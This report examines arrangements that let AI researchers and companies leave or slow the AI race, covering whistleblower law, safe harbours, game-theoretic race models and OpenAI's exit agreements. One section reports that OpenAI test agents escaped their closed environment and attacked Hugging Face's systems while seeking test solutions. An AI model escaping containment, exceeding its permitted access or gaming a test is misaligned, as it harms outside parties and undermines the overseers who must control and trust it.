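# Exit Ramps from the AI Race: Amnesties, Whistleblower Protection, Safe Harbours and Return

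## What is an exit ramp from an AI race?

An exit ramp from an AI race is an arrangement that makes it easier to leave, slow down or speak out about an unsafe competition to build more capable artificial intelligence. One example is a law that forbids employers to fire engineers for reporting a danger. Another is a rule that lets rival companies postpone their next models together without being sued for it. Few such arrangements exist for AI. The heads of the largest American AI companies spent the autumn of 2026 calling for a slowdown, but no new laws or real enforcement had followed by early December, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an article from the news site Axios.

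### Who is racing, and for what

The competitors are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are a little behind them.

Those in the race want several things at once. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, by the technology columnist Siegler (2026), lists artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), recursive self-improvement (AI systems that take over the design and training of their own successors), talented staff, the best models, and sometimes just the best test scores. A great deal of money is also at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, which UA.News'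 *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes as the largest initial share sale in history.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, a company that waits for half a year may lose its place entirely.

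Competition this close can turn into a race to the bottom, in which each company trims its precautions because it expects its rivals to trim theirs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that this danger is real but argues that a careful company can also raise its rivals' standards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The only evidence here is his account of his own company. If he is right, any exit ramp has a drawback, because a careful developer that takes it no longer pushes up the standards of the developers that remain.

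People who agree that the race is dangerous disagree about whether anyone should leave it. Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers pacing, or slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) instead proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, using the time to negotiate an international deal with China, and resuming slowly only if the talks fail. An exit ramp can change how much a developer or researcher stands to lose after deciding that the race has become unsafe, but it cannot settle this dispute.

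### The Hugging Face incident

Most of the 2026 proposals respond to an incident that July, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without constant human supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual refusals for the purpose. About 1,200 agents escaped the closed test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. On 16 July, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not yet know whose system it was, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. OpenAI (2026) announced on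 21 July that its own models were responsible, and wrote that they had been looking for the solutions to the test. OpenAI credited its security team with finding the anomalous activity internally, while Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two fuller reports released on 26 August, a 37-page account by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had asked to examine the events of 7 to 13 July.

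The public therefore heard about the break-in from the victim five days before hearing from the developer. Lau and colleagues record that on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would, among other things, create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. A week later, more than 1,000 employees of the leading developers signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September, Amodei cited the break-in when he called for pacing.

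### Three kinds of leaver

A researcher, a single company and a group of companies can each leave the race, and each pays a different price.

A researcher can leave by resigning, or speak out by reporting a danger to a manager, an authority or the public. Either step can mean losing salary, company shares and the goodwill of future employers. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). The usual safeguard is whistleblower protection, a legal ban on retaliation against insiders who report danger or wrongdoing. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, loss of equity and lawsuits. If a nurse tells an inspector that her hospital reuses disposable needles, for instance, the law forbids the hospital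 to sack her for it. Most US federal civil servants have had such protection since 1989 (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026).

Ordinary whistleblower laws suit AI researchers badly because they protect people who report violations of the law, and many of the dangers that worry these researchers don't yet involve breaking any law. A bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would also cover reports that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Its reasonable-belief standard would protect people who had good grounds for a report, even if it proved mistaken. Congress had not passed the bill by November 2026. Even a good whistleblower law would do little for a researcher who resigns quietly and reports nothing.

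A company leaves the race by stopping or delaying its work, and it can also speak out by disclosing its own failures. Delay means losing revenue and competitive position. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Disclosure is also risky, because investigators and claimants can use an admission against the company. Ten days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, a group of watchdog organisations and technology experts called on Congress to investigate.

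Amnesties and safe harbours can both reduce the legal risk of leaving the race. In an amnesty, which competition lawyers call leniency, the authority waives some or all of the penalty for past misconduct if the offender discloses it and cooperates. Tax offices do this when they let people declare hidden income before a deadline, pay the tax and escape the fine. A safe harbour sets out in advance which conduct will keep someone clear of liability or prosecution. Good Samaritan laws, for example, protect a passer-by who gives first aid in good faith and breaks the patient's rib despite taking reasonable care. In AI, an amnesty might cover a developer that admits it concealed a dangerous test result, while a safe harbour might cover a developer whose model did harm even though it ran every test on an agreed list before release.

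Several companies can slow down together, which removes much of the competitive disadvantage because none of them gains ground on the others. Siegler compares this to the safety car in Formula One. After a crash, the drivers line up behind it at reduced speed, and no one may overtake until the track is clear. He adds that the comparison is imperfect because the AI companies have no formal agreement to slow down.

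A formal agreement would bring legal trouble. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids many agreements between rivals to produce less, because they usually raise prices for customers. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, bread gets more expensive. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a restriction of that kind. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down, and that they had based their complaint on the companies' own public statements.

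An antitrust waiver permits competitors to make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Since 1961, for example, Congress has let the teams of a professional football league, which are separate businesses, sell their television rights as a single package. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning the creation of a barrier that keeps new competitors out.

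Reintegration, which matters to all of these leavers, is the return to work, funding, markets or good standing of someone who left or disclosed. Military reservists in the United States, for example, generally have a right to get their civilian jobs back when they return from active duty. A researcher who reported a danger might need help to find another post in the field, and a company that paused might need to recover its customers or its access to computing power. The terms of return also affect the decision to leave, because people who expect never to be allowed back have a strong reason to stay.

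### Why "leaving" and not "defecting"

Writers on races and arms control often use the word "defection", which has two nearly opposite meanings here. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a player defects by breaking off cooperation for private gain. If two developers agree to wait a year before training larger models and one secretly goes ahead, that developer has defected. In ordinary speech, a defector is someone who abandons their own side, like a Cold War pilot who lands his aircraft in enemy territory. In this sense, the defector is the researcher who walks out of the company, or the company that drops out of the race.

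"Defector" can thus describe both the developer that refuses to slow down and the developer that slows down first. A proposal to "punish defectors" could mean enforcing a slowdown or persecuting whistleblowers. "Leaving the race" has only one meaning, which is to stop, delay or withdraw from competitive development.

### Four tests of a promise

Every exit ramp depends on a promise, such as not to prosecute, sue, retaliate or race ahead while others wait. A promise is credible if its maker will still have reason to keep it when the time comes, or if someone can compel them to. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a well-known example from OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The quoted sentence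 names no outside judge to decide which projects qualify or how close they must be. Four questions expose such weaknesses. Does the promise cover the real loss? Who can revoke it? Can anyone check compliance? Can those who were never careful abuse it?

Promises often cover a smaller loss than the one the leaver fears. A right to get one's job back does little for a researcher who mainly fears losing shares worth millions. Protection from lawsuits removes a company's legal risk from disclosure but does not make up the months it lost to a rival, which may be the larger loss.

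How easily a promise can be revoked depends on who made it and in what form. An agency can withdraw its guidance, and a new administration can change its enforcement policy. Congress can repeal a statute, though that takes far more effort. Some promises also don't bind everyone who could do the damage. Private parties can bring antitrust suits in the United States, so an assurance from federal officials alone would not have stopped the four consumers from suing. A company's promise to itself is the easiest to revoke. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to resume.

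The same delay shows how hard it is to check compliance. According to the blog post, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post still accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a confirmed date would not show how much development had slowed, because smaller-scale research continued during the delay, according to UA.News. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an independent expert with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic says it has begun to work with such evaluators. They could reveal much more than press releases do, provided the company lets them report what they find.

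Each instrument can be abused in a different way. A reckless company might hide its failures for years and claim an amnesty the week before investigators arrive, while a rival that spent heavily on safety gets nothing for it. A safe harbour with weak conditions would protect any developer that filled in the forms. In a joint slowdown, a company that had fallen behind could sign up and secretly use the time to catch up. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes a related complaint about Amodei's plan for mandatory audits and evaluators. Ya Libnan reports that he calls it "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones cannot. Stricter conditions would keep out more careless developers, but they would also increase the expense and legal risk for careful developers that want to use the ramp.

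## Why is it costly for one developer to stop alone?

A developer that stops alone gives up its chance of winning but still faces the risks from whatever its rivals build. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) read the exchange as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

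### Only the winner's precautions count

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the risk of disaster is 30%, however careful the other teams were.

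A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The disaster therefore hits every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out when it restates the model. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 minus its "enmity" (*e*). A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

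Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth its safety level times its enmity. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals µ/(*en*), capped at 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity and falls as µ grows, because cutting safety then has less effect on who wins.

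Knowledge changes the result. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3 over the second team, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. This is worrying for the AI industry because Amodei estimates that its leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

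When both µ and enmity are low, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. More teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not let a team leave the race, but its formulas can be used to calculate what a team would lose by leaving. Take five teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals', with µ at 2. At an enmity of 1, a team gets no value from a rival's success, so leaving is worth nothing, while staying is worth 0.08. This is true even though one departure would cut the risk of disaster from 60% to 50%. At an enmity of 0.5, staying is worth 0.48 and leaving is worth 0.50, because the four remaining teams would take full precautions and the leaver would get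 half the value of their success. Anything that gives a leaver a stake in its rivals' success, such as a share of their profits, reduces what it loses by leaving.

### Short races and long races

The teams in that model choose once and simultaneously, so none can respond to another's choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, spread the race over many rounds. In each round a team develops either safely, which costs money and is slow, or unsafely, which is free and faster. Teams earn some income every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that develops unsafely may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, and this risk rises with the share of rounds in which it did so.

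Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have done well for others instead of calculating the best one. In their model, a team is always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team starts safely and then copies what its opponent did in the previous round.

In a short race, the prize is much larger than the income from each round. Two safe teams split the prize, and so do two unsafe teams, but the unsafe teams finish sooner and so earn more per round, unless a setback strikes. Teams are therefore better off all being safe only when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/speed, where speed is the pace of an unsafe team relative to a safe one. But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which makes unsafe development more attractive to each team than it is to the group. As a result, safe development spreads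 only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3 × speed). If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain if all were safe, yet unsafe development takes over. Conditionally safe teams do no better than always safe ones, because a single careful round is enough to put them behind.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and both careful strategies do better than cutting corners. Speed also matters less than the chance that an unsafe team gets caught. Han and colleagues find conditions in which teams in a long race are too careful and a regulator should encourage risk. But they measure welfare as the average payoff of the players, so harm to the public doesn't count against the fast developers.

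The dilemma zone grows with more teams, since one unsafe team is enough to beat all the careful ones. A developer therefore has the most to lose by stopping alone when it has many rivals and expects the decisive breakthrough soon.

### Pledges, rewards and sanctions

The same group then compared sanctions with rewards as ways out of the dilemma zone, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). A punisher develops safely and slows down any opponent that developed unsafely in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities. A rewarder speeds up a safe opponent by sharing knowledge or staff. Both lose some of their own speed by doing this.

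Sanctions reduced unsafe development under a wider range of conditions than rewards did, even when they slowed the punisher as much as the target. Rewards did better only when they slowed the giver substantially and sped up the recipient much more. If a reward takes 1.5 units of speed from the giver and adds 3 to the recipient, rewarders can compete with unsafe teams once the risk passes 44%, compared with 78% for safe teams that give no rewards. But rewarders remain rare, because safe teams that accept rewards and never give any do better. Where the risk was low, sanctions also suppressed fast development that would have left the players better off on average. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions once a high risk is clear.

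Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tested a narrower sanction that applies only to broken promises. Before the race, two teams can pledge to develop safely, and the pledge binds them only if both make it. If one then cuts corners, the other team or an outside institution slows it down. Teams that never pledged face no penalty for taking risks. At low risk, teams that refuse to pledge and develop fast come to dominate, which is also best for the teams as a group. At intermediate risk, teams that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats succeed. At high risk, teams develop safely without any pledge. Some cheats survive when punishing them slows the punisher as much as the cheat.

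In all these models, a player can see when its opponent has cut corners and can slow that opponent down by a fixed amount. Real developers can seldom do either. A law or contract that rewards or punishes developers would have to give someone both powers.

### What leaving costs: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Two labs race for a prize worth 100, and each has an equal chance of winning. There is a 10% chance of a disaster that would destroy the prize and mean a loss of 200 for each lab. Racing is therefore worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25 to each lab.

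If one lab leaves, the other carries on and the risk falls only to 8%. The lab that leaves has no chance of the prize but still faces the danger, so its expected payoff is −0.08 × 200 = −16. The lab that stays has an expected payoff of 0.92 × 100 − 16 = 76. Leaving therefore lowers a lab's expected payoff by 41, from 25 to −16, and a lab that considers only its own payoff will want more than 41 in compensation.

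The lab that stays gains 51 from its rival's departure, so it could pay slightly more than 41 and still benefit. It would not pay 60, so a payment that large would need money from a government or some other outsider, and it would reduce risk by just two percentage points.

Suppose someone promises the leaver 60. If the lab expects to receive the money with probability *q*, leaving is worth 60*q* − 16, which beats 25 only if *q* is above 0.68. With a promise of 45, the lab would have to be 91% sure. If a disaster would bankrupt the payer too, the money can arrive only in the 92% of cases without one. The promise of 60 then works only if the lab is at least 74% sure that a solvent payer would honour it. A smaller payment into a locked account might therefore persuade a lab to leave when a larger promise from a politician would not.

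Leaving together is better for both labs than racing only if each has something else worth more than 25, such as the income from its existing models. Suppose that income is worth 40. Either lab could still return in secret and collect 76 as the only one racing. If discovery would bring the other lab straight back, a lab that was caught would get 25 from an equal race, and cheating would be worth more than staying out unless the chance of discovery was above 71%. At a 50% chance, the agreement would also need to fine a lab caught cheating more than 21.

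A worse disaster changes the problem. The table shows what one lab can expect when the loss to each lab from a disaster is 200, as above, and when it is 1,000.

| | Disaster costs 200 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs race | 25 | −55 |
| This lab races, the other leaves | 76 | 12 |
| This lab leaves, the other races | −16 | −80 |
| Both labs leave | 40 | 40 |

At 200 the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. At 1,000 a lab still prefers to race if its rival races, but prefers to stay out if its rival stays out. This is a coordination problem, and if each lab could be sure the other would stay out, neither would need compensation or fines to do the same.

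### Seeing a rival stop

Fudenberg and Koh model such a coordination problem over time. Two companies keep improving their technology, which raises their profits but also the risk of a disaster that would end all profits for both. Either company can stop for good at any moment and continue to earn from what it has already built. If each immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will follow. Competition for customers delays that point. In one example, the companies stop after about 1.0 unit of development if market shares are fixed, but between 1.9 and 3.5 units if better technology wins customers from the rival.

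A company that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival finds out, so slow detection makes stopping much riskier. If detection is slow enough, the companies may race forever, in which case disaster is certain. Disaster is also certain, however fast detection is, if each company thinks it too likely that the other will never stop. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. Better monitoring can do harm at that level of trust, because each company may wait for proof that the other has stopped first. Only much faster detection removes the temptation to wait.

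This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually makes a race more dangerous, but they were considering information about capability. A leader has reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but if it learns that the rival has stopped, it can stop too without losing its lead. Ideally, then, an inspector would confirm that a developer had stopped without revealing how far it had got. The experts whom Nolan consulted about the July 2026 employee letter similarly thought that AI companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

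### Experiments with human players

Researchers have rarely tested these ideas on people. The web page for *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, a Teesside University project that began in 2023, says that such experiments had been useful for climate risks but that nobody had run them for AI risks. The project helped fund an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

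The experiment paired 338 people recruited online, each playing a company that was developing a technology. In every round, players chose between a safe move, which took them forward one step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5. Against a safe opponent, a safe move earned 1 point and an unsafe move earned 2.4. Against an unsafe opponent, a safe move earned 0.6 points and an unsafe move earned 2. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But anyone who won or tied could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe moves to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

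Under these rules, two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each from a race of average length, while two in the 90% group who were always unsafe could expect about 7 each. Players in every group still chose unsafe moves often. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, but they found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict unsafe moves either.

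The opponent's last move was a better predictor of unsafe moves. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just made a safe move, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe moves, the odds of an unsafe move fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe move while their opponent made a safe one, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another unsafe move.

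Fernández Domingos and Han looked at these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. Players also risked only their own winnings and could not leave. The experiment gives some support to the idea that cutting corners spreads from one rival to the next, but it did not test whether an exit ramp would interrupt that spread. The researchers suggest that later experiments try coordinated slowdowns and ways to protect players who have fallen behind.

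### Is it really a race?

Some critics think the race models get the incentives wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes the payoffs. According to the paper, the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters of racing believe, and racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If the added danger is large enough, racing is not in the racer's own interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In the illustration above, a lab would leave without compensation if the disaster cost it more than 2,250, because the two-point fall in risk would then be worth more than its share of the prize.

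By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if players lose enough by coming second, they may race as though the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe. The illustration gives the same result if one lab's departure doesn't reduce the risk at all. Each lab then faces a 10% chance of disaster whether it stays or leaves, so the disaster doesn't affect its decision, and staying is always better by 45. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much one developer's exit would reduce the total danger. The exit of a developer with a long lead might reduce it considerably, at least for a time, while the exit of one of several near-equals would hardly change it.

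Another objection is that talk of a race helps to create one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite work warning that race rhetoric may undermine cooperation on responsible AI, including a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh. The modellers largely accept this. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), an early draft of the evolutionary model, Han, Pereira and colleagues warned that advertising artificial general intelligence as imminent could speed up the race and weaken precautions, because short races favour those who cut corners. In 2020 the group added that belief in the race could do harm whether or not the race was real.

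A developer cannot end the rivalry by refusing to call it a race. Its competitors may still believe in the race and act on that belief, in which case it loses ground by stopping, even if the race began as rhetoric. If developers overestimate how fast their rivals are moving, reliable evidence of the true pace could reduce what they lose by stopping, without any payment. If their fears are justified, the evidence would confirm them, and a developer that stopped alone would still need compensation.

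## What do researchers lose when they leave or speak out?

A researcher who leaves a frontier developer can lose shares, salary, a visa and the freedom to talk about the job. Most of these losses come from contracts signed when the researcher joins or leaves.

### Shares, pay and the terms that put them at risk

The largest loss is usually equity. Start-ups often pay their staff mainly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually. Someone with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would own $1.5 million of it after eighteen months and would give up the other $2.5 million by resigning. Many companies also set a minimum period before anything vests. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with none of its shares when he resigned in September 2026. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and needed six.

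A contract may let a company cancel or repurchase an employee's equity even after it has vested. Employees tend to assume that nobody can take it back, according to a Vox article reposted by North County Cruisers. A private company can also control who sells and when, because its shares don't trade on a public market. If it shuts a former employee out of its occasional share sales, that person may be a millionaire on paper and still unable to pay a lawyer. A stock market listing weakens this pressure, since former staff can then sell without the company's help once any initial restrictions expire.

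Researchers who quit or are fired lose their salary, and most American technology companies employ people "at will", so they can dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff are on such terms and could also lose lucrative future payouts. Foreign researchers may lose the right to stay in the country. The H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, depends on an employer's sponsorship, and a holder who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave, far less time than a lawsuit over the dismissal would take.

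Other clauses restrict speech. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true. A confidentiality agreement forbids disclosing internal information, whether or not it is critical of the company. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Meta used such a clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting *Careless People*, her book about the company. Transformer reported that at a London event in late 2025, she theatrically sealed her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

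A non-compete clause temporarily bars someone who leaves a company from working for its rivals. California, where much of the industry is based, refuses to enforce most of these clauses, but British courts enforce those they consider reasonable. British employers can also use long notice periods, so a researcher in London might spend six months at home on full pay before starting a new job, which is a long absence from such a fast-moving field. These terms most affect people who want to move to a more careful developer, and hardly affect those leaving the industry for good.

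### The OpenAI exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years. In April 2024 he announced his resignation on the forum LessWrong without mentioning money. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises insiders and campaigns on their behalf, describes what followed. On 11 May Kokotajlo confirmed in a comment that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, so losing it would have left the family with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. He still could not speak entirely freely, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined OpenAI.

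On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, risked losing vested equity. Piper later reported that some leavers had only seven days to sign and that the company could also block them from selling shares. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". The secrecy made the threat more effective, because everyone before Kokotajlo had apparently signed and so could not warn the next person to leave.

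OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication, according to Piper. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on X. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never taken any back and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published leaked documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023 with his signature. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed such documents too. Altman's signature makes his account harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he read every clause.

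Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit agreement and promised to release earlier leavers from theirs, unless the promise was mutual. Kokotajlo seems to have kept his shares, but he did not know he would when he resigned, and the company changed its mind because of press coverage. No law stopped another developer from offering its staff the terms that OpenAI had dropped.

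It is also hard to tell how many people OpenAI released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post co-authored by Adam Scholl, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement. AIWI cites this estimate and counts only five who have publicly confirmed their release. The others may have been released and not wish to discuss it, or they may still be bound by the agreement and unable to say so.

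Kokotajlo and a former OpenAI engineer, Daniel Ziegler, then helped organise a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which appeared on 4 June. Thirteen people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six of them anonymously. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous channels for reporting, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April and a new safety committee. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

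In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning the authorities. According to Transformer, the terms appeared to require employees to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators, while OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar such reports. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that month. The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted on the complaint.

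Anthropic, like OpenAI, used non-disparagement terms, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that they had been part of its standard severance agreements. He wrote that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them.

### Dismissals since 2024

When an employer dismisses someone who has raised concerns, the two sides often give different reasons. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in the spring of 2024, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI disputed that his security concerns had led to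 his dismissal, and no court or regulator has ruled on the matter.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. According to Sofokleous10's *OpenAI* (2026), a Greek article based on Wall Street Journal reporting, she doubted that the company could reliably block child exploitation material or keep minors away from erotic content, and she feared that users would become more emotionally attached to AI personalities. Thubron's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* reports that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. She called the allegation "absolutely false", while OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation,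 and that employees still at the company will draw their own conclusions. That may be true even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff who can't tell whether the dismissal was retaliation have reason to be cautious.

A similar dispute followed in October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the dismissed researchers expected their treatment to make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

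On 9 June 2026, Devin Kim sued his former employer xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and its parent company SpaceX in a California state court, alleging retaliation and wrongful discharge. He had joined xAI in 2024 and came to lead the development of research tools for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says he repeatedly warned that neglecting safety in the chatbot Grok "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Tying his warnings to unlawful acts may have strengthened his case, since most whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking.

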